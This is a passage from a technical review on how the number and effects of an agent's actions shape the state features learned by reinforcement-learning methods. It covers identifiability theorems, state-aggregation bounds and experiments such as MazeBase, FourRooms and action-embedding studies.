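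Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, show how to make the match exact. They replace each action with a string of about log₂ |A| binary choices. With four actions, the agent first chooses between two pairs of actions, then between the two actions in that pair. The environment does nothing until the string is complete. If the original state is Markov, it stays Markov once we add a record of the choices so far. A policy close enough to the best one in the recoded problem is also close to the best in the original.

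The drawback is a longer horizon. If each action takes d choices, the discount factor has to rise from γ to γ^(1/d), so that d choices discount the future as much as one action did. With 1,024 actions and γ = 0.99, d is 10 and the new discount factor is about 0.999. An agent that used to look roughly 100 steps ahead now has to look about 1,000 choices ahead.

The recoded agent can do everything the original could, but a control-based method may learn different features from it. Nine of every ten choices change only the record of earlier choices, so a method that compares states one choice apart would find the effects of the original actions only at the tenth choice. A method looking ten choices ahead could compare the effects of all the original actions.

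### What the bound does not limit

Decoding a one-bit action may require much more than one bit of information about the state. Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings and the agent has two buttons. One makes the dial jump to a random higher setting, and the other to a random lower one. If the encoder gave settings 300 and 700 the same code, a jump up from 300 to 700 would look the same as a jump down from 700 to 300. The same is true of any other two settings, so an inverse model can always identify the button only if the encoder gives each of the 1,024 settings its own code, which takes 10 bits.

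Now suppose the agent steps left or right around a circular track of 999 squares. As in the ring of six rooms, three labels are enough to identify every step, so the encoder needs only 1.58 bits. Both agents have two actions, and each action carries one bit. The size of the representation depends on what the actions do as well as how many there are.

The bound also does not limit features that a method keeps for other reasons. For example, an action-conditioned forward model gains 4 bits by encoding the looping television, however many actions the agent has.

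Adding actions can increase the minimum information an inverse model has to encode, or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it. An encoder that keeps everything that helps to identify an action from a large set also keeps everything that helps to identify one from any part of that set. However, adding actions can make the individual features less certain.

### Straight moves, diagonal moves and all eight

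Suppose an agent moves on an open grid and has two features, each with its own policy. If its actions are up, down, left and right, the features x and y reach the maximum total selectivity of 2. A diagonal move from (3, 5) to (4, 6) changes both x and y by 1, so it changes x + y by 2 and leaves x − y unchanged.

| Available moves | Best total for x and y | Best total for x + y and x − y |
|---|---|---|
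| four straight | 2 | 1 |
| four diagonal | 1 | 2 |
| all eight | 2 | 2 |

The camera and the floor are the same in every row. In its simplest form, the thesis is that an agent with straight moves should learn x and y, and one with diagonal moves should learn x + y and x − y.

With all eight moves the two pairs tie, because each policy can use whichever moves suit its feature. Any two of x, y, x + y and x − y score 2. Of x and x + y, for example, a step up changes only x + y, and a diagonal step down and to the right changes only x. These six pairs are equally good, whereas the four straight moves allow only one best pair (apart from the order, sign and scale of the features). Features rotated by 22.5 degrees, halfway between the straight and diagonal axes, score only 1.41. So training would tend toward one of several separate solutions, and the starting weights might determine which.

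Five moves are enough to create rivals. The MazeBase agent had the four straight moves and one diagonal, "down and left". By the selectivity formula, the diagonal lets x − y pair with either x or y as successfully as x pairs with y. The MazeBase tests did not test this prediction because they used codes instead of numbered features.

More than one description is valid here, as with the lamp and the blinking bulb. An agent that learned x + y and x − y from eight moves would not have made a mistake, even though its features would score badly when compared with x and y.

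#### Which condition of the ACF theorem fails?

The identifiability theorem in *From Pixels to Factors* requires a sparse solution, in which the comparison between each action and doing nothing depends on at most one feature. The four diagonal moves break this condition if the features are x and y, and the four straight moves break it if they are x + y and x − y. No other pair satisfies it, because the moves run along four different lines and each of the two features can change alone along only one.

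The theorem then gives no guarantee, though ACF could still work if a weaker kind of sparsity favours the right features. The most obvious measure is the total number of feature responses across all moves, but it doesn't distinguish x and y from the other five pairs. The pair x and y gives 4 responses to the straight moves and 8 to the diagonal ones, or 12 in all, and each of the other pairs also gives 12.

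Randomness in the environment could break the tie between the pair x and y and the pair x + y and x − y. Suppose each move sometimes slips by a square, independently in x and in y. A slip in x alone changes both x + y and x − y, so they are no longer independent given the state and action. ACF's forward model assumes that features are independent in this sense, so x and y would fit the data better. If the slips were Gaussian with the same variance in both directions, x + y and x − y would stay independent and the tie would remain.

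### How many actions separate K factors?

Several theorems give the number of different conditions a learner must observe to separate K factors. They come from neighbouring fields and make different assumptions, so their numbers can differ without contradicting each other.

**Nonlinear ICA.** Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering separate sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from recordings of a crowded room. Independence alone can't identify the sources if the mixing is nonlinear. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) solved this by adding an observed variable u that affects the sources, such as the time, a class label or, for an agent, the action. The sources must be independent of one another given u. GCL, the method that came closest to ACF in the earlier comparison,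 is based on this work.

The main theorem requires 2K + 1 values of u for K factors, so two factors would need five actions. The 2K comes from the slope and curvature of each factor's log-probability. Changing u must alter these 2K numbers in independent ways, and the extra value serves as a baseline.

Having enough actions doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each action shifts a factor's average and adds Gaussian noise of a fixed width. The slope of the log-probability then depends on the action but the curvature doesn't, so the condition fails however many actions the agent has. A second theorem covers this case and needs only K + 1 suitable values of u, but it recovers the factors only up to a linear mixture, so x and y can't be distinguished from x + y and x − y.

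**One intervention per factor.** *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) allows the factors to influence one another but assumes that all the relationships are linear. Interventions correspond to actions here, and undisturbed data correspond to waiting. A "perfect" intervention cuts a factor off from whatever normally influences it. The paper proves that K perfect interventions, one on each factor, are enough when combined with undisturbed data, and that fewer are not enough in the worst case.

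Their two-factor example shows what can go wrong. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent noise with variance 1, and let

Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

where the learner sees only X₁ and X₂. Substituting gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. A rival model could therefore treat ε₁ and ε₂ as the factors, with no influence between them. Intervening on Z₂ to reduce its variance to ¼ doesn't help, because both models predict the same data. Intervening on Z₁ does. If the intervention cuts the link from Z₂ and leaves the noise ε₁ alone, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8 in the original model and stays at 20 in the rival one.

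If interventions alter links without cutting them, one per factor is enough to learn which factors are upstream of which, but not to learn every direct link. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) showed that one perfect intervention per factor is still enough when there are more factors than observed variables, provided the noise is not Gaussian, but the learner then has to use more than variances and covariances.

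**Binary interactions.** *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest count of required actions. It assumes that each factor behaves in exactly two ways, one when the agent interacts with it and one when it doesn't. Under this assumption, as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions can be enough for K factors, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, even if the learner doesn't know which actions affect which factors.

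To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the agent can wait or press one of two buttons. Button A affects a lamp and a radio, and button B affects a fan and the radio. Each device responds to a different set of buttons, so the agent can tell all three apart by using both buttons and waiting. With m buttons there are 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty sets, so the agent can distinguish up to seven devices with three buttons and up to 127 with seven.

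The assumption of two behaviours rules out many mixtures. If x and y each have an average change of 0 or 1, then x − y can have an average change of −1, 0 or 1, which is three values where the assumption allows two. But the assumption also excludes the ordinary grid, where x itself changes by −1, 0 or 1 because the agent can step both left and right. It holds for an agent that can only wait, step right or step up, but the theorem no longer applies if that agent can also step left or down.

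The theorem also requires the actions' effects to vary enough. For Gaussian noise of a fixed width, each action's effect must depend on the previous state, in a different way for each factor. A step that always adds one square doesn't meet this requirement.

ACF's own proof compares K actions from one starting state, each affecting a different factor, with doing nothing. That makes K + 1 actions. The counts compare as follows:

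| Result | Conditions needed | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues, general case | 2K + 1 values of u | 5 | 21 | 201 |
| Hyvärinen and colleagues, simplest distributions, up to a linear mixture | K + 1 values of u | 3 | 11 | 101 |
| Squires and colleagues | K interventions and undisturbed data | 3 | 11 | 101 |
| ACF proof | K actions and waiting | 3 | 11 | 101 |
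| Lippe and colleagues, if the state doesn't alter which factors an action affects | ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions | 3 | 5 | 8 |

None of these numbers is a general minimum for an agent. Most of the results show that a given number of conditions is enough under certain assumptions. Only Squires and colleagues also prove that fewer can fail, and their proof is for static linear systems.

#### When the pattern matters more than the number

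*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2024) uses a graph with an arrow from each action variable to the factors it affects, and from each factor to the factors it affects at later steps. The learner looks for features that explain the data with as few arrows as possible. How far this separates the factors depends on the pattern of arrows.

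Their examples show that the number of factors each action affects doesn't determine whether the factors can be separated. Some factors can stay mixed even if each action affects only one, and all of them can be separated even if each action affects several. Suppose a single action affects x, while y and z drift randomly in the same way. A rotation that mixes x with y makes two features respond to the action instead of one, so sparsity rules it out. Sparsity doesn't rule out a rotation that mixes y with z, because still only one feature responds to the action.

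The agent may not need actions to separate the factors. In some examples, the way factors depend on their own past is enough to separate them completely. In another, a remote control moves a robot, the robot can push a ball, and a tree stands still. The action directly affects only the robot, but the sparse links between the three objects give the learner more information for separating them.

Links over time can also compete with the actions. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a system in which one action affects one factor and the factors influence one another symmetrically. Here is a version with two factors:

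x′ = 0.5x + 0.3y + a + noise, y′ = 0.3x + 0.5y + noise

This graph has one arrow from the action and four between the factors. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variance, we can describe the same data with u = x + y and v = x − y:

u′ = 0.8u + a + noise, v′ = 0.2v + a + noise

Now there are two arrows from the action and only two over time. A learner that minimises the arrows from the action would choose x and y. One that minimises the total would choose u and v, which have four arrows instead of five. The action space is the same in both cases, so the objective determines which features the agent learns.

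### One action can serve several factors

A household robot can use one "press" action to operate a lamp, a radio or a lift, depending on where its hand is, so it doesn't need a separate action for every object. In FourRooms, one of the environments used to test ACF, stepping forward changes the agent's x-coordinate if it faces east and its y-coordinate if it faces north.

A proof can use state-dependent effects in place of extra actions. Suppose an agent can only wait or press a "go" button. An arrow on the wall points right or up at random and changes at every step. Pressing the button moves the agent one square in the direction the arrow was pointing. The agent could arrive at square (3, 3) by moving right from (2, 3) or up from (3, 2). Comparing pressing the button with waiting reveals x in the first case and y in the second.

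ACF's proof uses such comparisons to work out how the features relate to the factors at the next state. The proof takes all the comparisons from one starting state, but the algebra would also work with different starting states, provided they could all lead to the same next state. One button could then supply comparisons that would otherwise require two. The theorem still doesn't cover the arrow, because no action affects it.

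This substitution is less straightforward in FourRooms because stepping forward doesn't turn the agent, so a step taken facing east never leads to the same state as one taken facing north. But the agent can also step sideways, so it can change either x or y without turning.

Hyvärinen and colleagues' theorem can similarly be satisfied with fewer than 2K + 1 actions. It requires 2K + 1 values of the variable u, which can include the previous observation as well as the action, so some of those values can come from different earlier states. The theorem requires 2K + 1 actions only if u contains the action alone.

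State-dependence can raise the number of actions needed to meet Lippe and colleagues' condition. The condition requires each factor to respond to its own pattern of actions in every previous state. The agent with the "go" button does not meet this condition, because no action affects y while the arrow points right. If a robot arm can move only the object it touches, it needs enough different movements to reach every object in any position. In the worst case, it needs different actions for every arrangement of the objects.

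A method that assumes fixed effects can fail for the same reason. DMS, the autoencoder-based method in the ACF experiments, looks for one sparse graph that holds in every state. In FourRooms, such a graph has to link "forward" to both x and y, although each step changes only one of them. *From Pixels to Factors* gives this as the reason DMS performed poorly there.

### Does the number of states grow with the number of actions?

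Hutter's *extreme state aggregation* is a way of compressing an agent's entire history into a limited set of abstract states. It puts two histories in the same group if, for every action, the best total reward the agent can expect after that action is nearly the same. An agent that treats the groups as ordinary states can still act almost optimally. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of groups needed is at most

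( 2 / (ε(1 − γ)³) )^|A|

where ε is the permitted loss in total discounted reward.

The exponent is the number of actions, because the method rounds each history's expected reward for each action to one of b values. This gives at most b² combinations with two actions and b¹⁰ with ten.

Majeed and Hutter reduced this bound with the binary choices described earlier. The agent then has only two options at a time, so the exponent is always 2. The value of b rises because the horizon is longer, but only slowly, and the new bound is

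4⌈1 − γ + log₂ |A|⌉⁶ / ( γ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶ )

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They describe this as logarithmic in the number of actions, although strictly it grows with the sixth power of the logarithm. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are:

| Actions | Original bound | Bound with binary choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 2.6 × 10³⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹² |
| 16 | 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ | 7.7 × 10¹² |

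Both columns are upper limits, so they don't show that an agent with more actions needs more states. In this example, duplicating an existing action multiplies the original bound by 20,000 but creates no new groups, because the duplicate always has the same expected reward as the action it copies. Majeed and Hutter warn that even the new bound is huge for any reasonable choice of γ and ε.

The groups also depend on reward, as in bisimulation, so they can leave out the lamp even if the agent has ten ways of switching it. The bounds are therefore little help in deciding how many controllable factors a representation should have. They show that an agent can avoid exponential growth in the number of abstract states by making its choices in stages. Majeed and Hutter suspect that a logarithmic bound also holds without the stages, but leave the question open.

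## Experiments that change the number of actions

In theory, adding a duplicate action should not change an agent's features, as long as the agent still makes each move as often as before. This is hard to test because changing the set of actions usually also changes what the agent sees and how quickly it learns.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether an agent with 16 actions learns different features from an agent with four, we should give both the same world, sensors, encoder and amount of data. We should also measure the features directly, for instance by testing how well each one predicts each true factor.

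"The same amount of data" can mean the same number of steps or the same number of tries per action. In 150,000 steps of random play, an agent with four actions tries each one about 37,500 times, while an agent with 16 tries each about 9,400 times. If we gave the second agent enough data to try every action 37,500 times, it would see four times as many images. Part of the network has to change too, because an inverse model needs an output for each action. With 16 actions, its loss also starts at 4 bits instead of 2, so if the encoder is also learning to reconstruct images, a fixed weighting may balance the two losses differently.

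Relabelling would remove most of these differences. We could record an agent making four moves, then split each move at random into four labels, so that "up" becomes "up 1", "up 2", "up 3" or "up 4". This would change the number of labels but not the pictures. The pictures contain no information about which "up" label we chose, so the best possible inverse loss rises by exactly 2 bits for every encoder, and the ranking of encoders stays the same. If the learned features still changed, the training process would have to be the cause. A second comparison could keep 16 actions but give them 16 different effects.

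None of the experiments below varies only the number of actions and then measures the features of the state, partly because changing the actions changes so much else. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that a new action space typically affects several parts of the learning process at once, possibly including exploration. They add that agents of different skill visit different parts of the state space. Training settings can also favour one action space over another. The researchers used default settings throughout because the available tuned settings had been optimised for one of the action spaces they were comparing.

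### When behaviour changes instead of the features

Two agents that behave differently see different things, so their networks' activity will differ even if their encoders are identical. Liu and Borisyuk (2024) faced this problem in a navigation task in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They did not vary the number of actions, but their solution would be useful to anyone who does.

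Their agents had to reach a hidden target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall blocked a shortcut into the corridor in some episodes and was missing in others. Some agents trained with the shortcut open in 10% of episodes, others with it open in up to 80%. The researchers measured how much a network's activity differed between approaching the shortcut and approaching the longer route. This difference grew during training, which suggested that the agents were learning to represent their planned route.

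But a skilled agent takes the shortcut when it is open and the long route otherwise, so it sees the pink wall only on the long route. A beginner takes the long route in both cases. The skilled agent's activity would therefore differ more between the two routes even if its network had learned nothing about routes.

Liu and Borisyuk repeated the measurement using only episodes with the shortcut open. They then took the recorded actions of one agent, which had used the shortcut about 60% of the time, and fed every network the resulting observations. In both tests the difference between the routes still grew with training, so the networks had learned something about the route. However, the gaps between agents from different training conditions shrank or disappeared, which means that some of the apparent differences in representation came from differences in behaviour.

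Researchers could compare action spaces by showing both encoders the same recorded pictures. Replaying recorded actions would work only if both agents could take them. Liu and Borisyuk caution that fixed observations can weaken or hide some representations, so it's best to measure the networks under their own policies as well.

### A second "up" and a diagonal

The MazeBase test in *Independently Controllable Factors* is one of the few that both added actions and examined the learned representation. The agent was a red circle in a 64-by-64-pixel maze with orange blocks it could not enter. It had six actions: the four straight moves, a second "up", and "down and left". This test used codes instead of numbered features.

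After training, the researchers sampled 1,000 steps and plotted how each one changed the representation. The changes formed four main clusters, which matched up, down, left and right. Both "up" actions belonged to the same cluster. "Down and left" formed no significant cluster of its own because, according to the researchers, the features for "down" and "left" already accounted for it.

The two "up" actions had to change the representation identically, because the encoder's only input is pictures and both actions lead from the same picture to the same next picture. The test does show that the method still worked with a duplicate action.

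The result for the diagonal action is more informative because that action has its own effect. The objective gives some reason to form a fifth cluster, since the selectivity ratio is roughly the number of codes when they are equally likely and easy to tell apart. Five distinct changes would score about 5, and four about 4.

The limit on the codes, whose numbers must lie between −1 and 1, may have made this harder. Suppose "down" changes the two features by (−1, −1) and "left" changes them by (−1, 1). If the representation is a regular grid, "down and left" changes them by (−2, 0), which no code can match. The encoder could bring this change within the limit by shrinking all the changes, but then the codes would be closer together and harder to tell apart. The missing cluster may therefore be due as much to the limit on the codes as to the fact that two other moves can replace the diagonal.

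The researchers also chose a representation with only two features so that they could plot it, which left no spare feature for the extra actions. They do not report a run without the two extra actions or a numerical score for the features. The paper's two-digit experiment had eight actions, but it also had different pictures and more factors, so comparing the two experiments would not isolate the effect of the number of actions.

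### Thousands of actions on a flat floor

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of actions much more widely. Their agent moved through a maze using actuators spaced evenly around its body, each pushing it in one direction. The agent chose which actuators to switch on, and the pushes added up. With 4, 8 and 12 actuators, it had 16 (2⁴), 256 (2⁸) and 4,096 (2¹²) possible actions.

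The method learned an embedding for each action, a short list of numbers that represents it. One network took the agent's positions before and after a step and produced two numbers, which a second part used to identify the action. The researchers trained this inverse model on 2,000 random trajectories and kept it fixed afterward. The policy chose a point in the two-dimensional embedding space, and the agent carried out the action whose embedding was most similar to that point.

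For the maze with 4,096 actions, the researchers plotted the learned embeddings beside the true displacements. Actions that moved the agent in similar ways had similar embeddings. Combinations of opposing actuators, which barely moved the agent, were near the centre, and those that pushed hard in one direction were near the edge. The embeddings recovered the two-dimensional layout of the displacements, except that they were somewhat squashed at the edges because the network limited their range.

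Ordinary actor-critic learning did worse as the number of actions grew, even though the goal stayed the same. The agent with the learned embeddings did consistently well for all three sizes of action set.

Two numbers were enough to describe each of the 4,096 actions, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent with that many actions needs only two features to represent states. The agent received its coordinates directly, and a fixed formula turned them into state features, so there was no state encoder whose features could change. The researchers also fixed the action embeddings at two numbers in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a network free to use more would have used only two.

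*Learning Action-Transferable Policy with Action Embedding* (2019) reached a similar result on a grid. It made each action a sequence of one, two or three moves, which gave 4, 16 or 64 actions over the same states. With 64 actions, the embeddings clustered by the actions' effects. They could also be added and subtracted in roughly the same way as the actions' displacements. For example, adding the embeddings of "up, up, left" and "up, left, right", then subtracting that of "left, right, left", gave roughly the embedding of "up, up, up".

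#### From 512 actions to 2,048

Pritz, Ma and Leung (2020), in *Jointly-Learned State-Action Embedding for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to addressing the question about state features. They used a similar world, divided into a 40-by-40 grid, and trained state and action embeddings together by having a forward model predict the next state from them. With nine actuators, or 512 actions, the state embeddings were arranged by position and reflected the L-shaped obstacle.

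The researchers then increased the number of actions to 2,048 and left the rest of the world unchanged. An agent that started with the old state embedding learned faster than one that started from scratch, so features learned with 512 actions were still useful with four times as many. This experiment only compared learning speeds. To compare the features directly, they would have needed to train separate encoders with 512 and 2,048 actions.

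Even that would not have varied the number of actions alone. If every actuator pushes equally hard, and we ignore noise, walls and rounding to grid squares, we can count how many different displacements each set of actions produces:

| Actuators | Actions | Different displacements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 256 | 81 |
| 9 | 512 | 343 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 361 |

With four actuators, the agent can move −1, 0 or 1 along each axis, which gives nine displacements. It can stay still along an axis in two ways, with the opposing actuators both off or both on. When there are 12 actuators, each has an opposite that can cancel it. None has an opposite when there are 11, and the only two actions that produce the same displacement are "all on" and "all off". Going from 11 actuators to 12 therefore doubles the number of actions but reduces the number of distinct displacements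 by more than four-fifths.

In the world with nine actuators, 512 actions produce only 343 different displacements. Training put similar actions close together, but Pritz and colleagues found that no two actions had exactly the same embedding, even when they produced the same displacement.

### Studies that measured performance

Many more experiments change the number of actions and measure how well the agent does. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the common practice of removing actions from video games before training. The effect depended on the game:

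- **Doom.** Adding buttons improved results in the harder scenarios.
- **Obstacle Tower**, a three-dimensional platform game. Letting the agent move backwards slowed learning.
- **StarCraft II**, a strategy game. Removing unnecessary actions helped in two of four small tasks and made no difference in the other two.
- **Atari.** Across the games tested, there was no clear overall difference between the full set of 18 actions and the smaller set that each game needs.

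The StarCraft result illustrates why performance is a poor guide to feature quality. In the two tasks where removing actions helped, it raised the score even at the start of training, when the policy was still random. Better features cannot explain that early gain, because the network had not yet had time to learn any.

In the driving game Enduro, agents with all 18 actions did better than agents with only the nine that the game needs, although the other nine are duplicates. The researchers do not explain this. Exploration may be a factor, since duplicate actions make some moves more common when an agent acts at random. An agent that drives forwards more often sees more of the road, which may change the features it learns.

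Kanervisto and colleagues also built a simple task in which the agent had to reach a goal. In one version, each added action moved the agent in a new direction, and in another, the added actions did nothing. Comparing the two separates the effect of adding new movements from the effect of having more actions. When the agent had to pick one action from a single list, it learned less well as the list grew. Treating each action as a separate on-or-off choice made the agent much less sensitive to the number of actions. But the agent received the direction of the goal as numbers, so it had little need to learn a representation of its surroundings, and the researchers reported only learning curves.

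#### A language model with useless actions

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model, to act in a grid world described to it only in text. In one task, the agent had to walk to a named object, which required three actions (turn left, turn right and go forward). In a second condition it could also pick up, drop and toggle objects, and a third condition also added "sleep", "do nothing" and "think".

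The language model learned as efficiently with nine actions as with three or six, while the other agents tested did worse as the number rose. The researchers suggest that the language model quickly learned to discard the useless actions. This is plausible, because a model trained on a great deal of text could already have learned that sleeping won't bring it closer to a door. However, the researchers ran each condition only twice.

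Going from three actions to six lets the agent move objects, which makes new factors controllable. Going from six to nine adds only actions that do nothing. With a control-based method, the model's representation of the room should therefore change after the first increase but not after the second. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because success rates alone can't reveal changes in the representation.

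The comparison also changed what the agent observed, because the text given to the language model at each step listed the available actions. Even a direct measurement of the model's internal features would have needed to separate the effect of having more actions from the effect of listing them in the text.

Equal performance would not prove that the features were the same, either, because an agent can sometimes plan just as well with rotated features.

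### Agents that build their own actions

Hou, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) gave their agent no list of actions in *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small network to write sequences of up to 64 bytes, and a decoder turned each sequence into a value, such as a whole number or a list. If the environment could use the value, it carried out the action. Otherwise, the environment stayed the same and the agent received a small penalty.

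The researchers trained the same kind of network separately on three tasks, and then tested each with 60 episodes:

| Task | Value the environment accepts | Attempts accepted in training | Successful test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | a whole number | 70.6% | 36 |
| Gridworld | a pair of numbers | about 1% | 50 |
| CartPole | a force | 57.9% | 29 |

In the successful Gridworld episodes, the agent used 2,959 different pairs of numbers. The environment squeezed each number into the range from −1 to 1, rotated the pair by a fixed angle, added it to the agent's position and rounded the result to a grid square. After rotation, neither number can exceed √2 (about 1.41) in magnitude, which rounds to 1, so the agent could make at most nine different moves, including staying where it was.

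So this agent can be counted as having 2,959 actions, if we count pairs, or only nine, if we count moves. One action can reveal at most log₂ 2,959, or 11.5 bits, by the first count and 3.2 bits by the second, which is the limit that matters for a control-based method. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend looking at the resulting changes in state as well as the variety of generated values.

The rejected attempts would also matter for an inverse model trained on these data. During Gridworld training, about 99% of attempts left the agent in place. Even if the accepted attempts had been spread evenly over nine moves, the effect of an average attempt would have provided only about 0.1 bits of information about the action. An encoder might need far more data to learn the same features, even though the agent's possible moves were ordinary. The study reported success rates and generated values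 but did not test what the network had learned about the state.

### Larger and smaller action vocabularies

Most other recent experiments on the number of actions involve latent action models whose codes come from a learned vocabulary. Researchers often try several vocabulary sizes to find one that works well. The vocabulary size affects how finely the model can describe actions, but not what the agent can do in its environment.

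*IPR-1* (2025) varied the vocabulary from 32 to 1,024 codes and tested how well the codes matched the keys that people pressed. With 128 codes or fewer, the model used only a few of them, and each one mixed different key combinations. The researchers chose 256 codes, which matched the human actions better and gave the best performance. Too small a vocabulary can apparently make different actions hard to distinguish, but the researchers did not test whether it also made the model's representation of the state less precise.

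Other studies measured only performance, with mixed results. In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026), vocabularies of 64, 128 and 256 codes worked about equally well. In *ELA* (2026), which learns robot tasks from video, the success rate on two tasks rose from 0.47 with 625 codes to 0.83 with 6,561, but 16,807 codes brought little or no further benefit.

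*ELA* describes each action with a sequence of 16 codes, but it also tests shorter and longer sequences. Four codes from the vocabulary of 6,561 can carry at most 51 bits, while 16 codes from the vocabulary of 625 can carry 149. Yet the shorter sequence had the higher success rate, 0.59 against 0.47, so the codes' total capacity does not explain the results.

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) reduced a real action space instead. In a task where a cart balances a pole, an agent earned almost the same reward with a small, carefully chosen set of actions as with the full set. But the researchers gave the agent the state as four known variables, divided into 125 cells, so it had no features to learn.

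There is little direct evidence about how the number of actions affects state features. In their 2025 survey, Echchahed and Castro list learning state and action representations together as a direction for future work, although Pritz and colleagues had already tried it.

Lippe and colleagues published suitable test environments, synthetic systems with six and nine factors, including versions with a minimal number of interactions. By their formula, four actions can be enough for six factors, and five for nine. But with fewer actions than factors, some actions have to affect several factors at once. Such a system would therefore differ from one with an action for every factor in what the actions do as well as how many there are.

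## Experiments that change what the actions do

Researchers can also keep the number of actions fixed and change their effects, for example by making an agent's steps longer or making its moves depend on which way it faces. In theory, such changes are more likely to produce new features than extra actions are, because an extra action may only duplicate an existing one. There is also somewhat more evidence that they do, though most of it comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

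### Longer steps, larger regions

The most direct test is in *Involving Motor Capabilities in the Formation of Sensory Space Representations* (Weiller, Märtin and colleagues, 2010), which did not use deep reinforcement learning. The study simulated agents in three flat arenas, each about 20 units across. Every agent could move in eight directions, but a step could be 1, 2, 3 or 4 units long. The study also varied the amount of random error in the length and direction of each step.

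The agents received their position directly, with no images and no reward. An algorithm divided each arena into regions, and the representation of a position was simply the region that contained it. The aim was to make the result of each action predictable. For region i, the researchers measured predictability as

average over actions a of √( Σⱼ p(j | i, a)² )

where p(j | i, a) is the probability that action a takes the agent from region i to region j. The score is 1 if each action always leads to one particular region, and 0.71 if each is equally likely to lead to either of two.

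A single region covering the whole arena would score 1 but be useless, much like a collapsed encoder. The objective therefore penalised regions that the agent often failed to leave in one step, and favoured regions whose actions led to different places. The algorithm started from a random division, then repeatedly split the less predictable regions or merged regions whose actions had similar results.

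It produced compact, fairly round regions, which the researchers compared to place fields, the areas of an environment where particular neurons in an animal's hippocampus become active. The regions also helped somewhat with planning. Using them, agents with one-unit steps needed an average of 16.4 moves to reach a goal with 95% probability, compared with 18.0 with the same number of randomly placed regions.

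Longer steps led to larger regions. Errors in direction also enlarged them, especially when the steps were long. A typical error of 12.3 degrees shifts the end of a one-unit step sideways by about 0.2 units and the end of a four-unit step by about 0.9, so wider regions help keep the result predictable. Step length also affected the layout of the regions, and agents with similar step lengths had the most similar layouts.

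So the agents' reach changed the representation even though the number of actions stayed the same. Part of this follows from the penalty on staying put. An agent with one-unit steps will often fail to leave a region three units wide, while an agent with four-unit steps will almost always leave it, so only the second agent can use regions of that size. Reach can also determine which parts of the environment affect the representation at all. In the tests of action-bisimulation, for instance, obstacles the agent could never reach had no effect on its features.

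In a further test in the circular arena, Weiller and colleagues withheld the agents' actions from the algorithm. The agents moved as before, but the algorithm received only data on how often one position followed another. The average region became 3.1 times larger for one-unit steps, 3.5 times for two-unit steps, and about 4.5 times for three and four units. The regions were also less compact and varied far more in size. When the researchers evaluated both kinds of region with the actions known, predictability was 0.10 lower on average for the regions learned without actions.

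One likely reason is that, when the action is hidden, the agent could have moved in any of eight directions. If these lead to eight different regions, predictability is 0.35, but if they lead to only four, it rises to 0.5. Larger regions can therefore score higher, even though they locate the agent less precisely.

This is good evidence that the effects of actions, and information about which action the agent took, can shape a representation under this kind of objective. It is weaker evidence about neural networks that learn from images, because the algorithm was given the positions and only had to group them.

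### An agent that can turn

ACF's test environments include Grid2D, which needs two factors, and FourRooms, which needs a third for orientation because its agent can also turn. ACF separated the factors less well in FourRooms.

However, the two experiments differ in more than turning. *From Pixels to Factors* reports that the Grid2D agent has five actions, including waiting, while the FourRooms agent has ten, including picking up and opening things. Grid2D is a continuous space, and FourRooms is a 16-by-16 grid divided by walls. The researchers also chose the size of each representation by hand, with two features for Grid2D and five for FourRooms. They inferred the need for a third factor from their analysis of the environment, so the experiment does not show that an encoder adds a feature when its agent gains the ability to turn.

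A cleaner test would put two agents in the same four rooms and draw each as an arrow. The first agent could turn, and its moves would depend on where its arrow pointed. The second would move in fixed directions while its arrow turned at random. Both encoders would receive the same kinds of picture, but a control-based method should encode the arrow's direction only for the first agent.

### Self-centred and map-centred actions

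*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a controlled comparison. Its agent shared a grid with a piece of food and a stationary rival. The agent earned 1,000 points for eating the food out of the rival's sight and lost 1,000 for eating it in view. The task was modelled on experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees took food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see.

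Some agents had self-centred vision, which showed everything relative to the agent's own position and heading, and others saw a fixed map. The researchers paired each kind of vision with each of two action sets, one self-centred (forward, backward, left and right) and one map-centred (north, south, east and west). Both sets also included standing still, so every agent had five actions.

Only the agents with self-centred vision and self-centred actions learned the task well. They ate the food in 93% of the cases where they should have, and left it alone in 99% of the others. Agents with the same vision but map-centred actions ate the food in only 33% of the cases where they should have. Agents with map vision did so in roughly 78%, with either set of actions.

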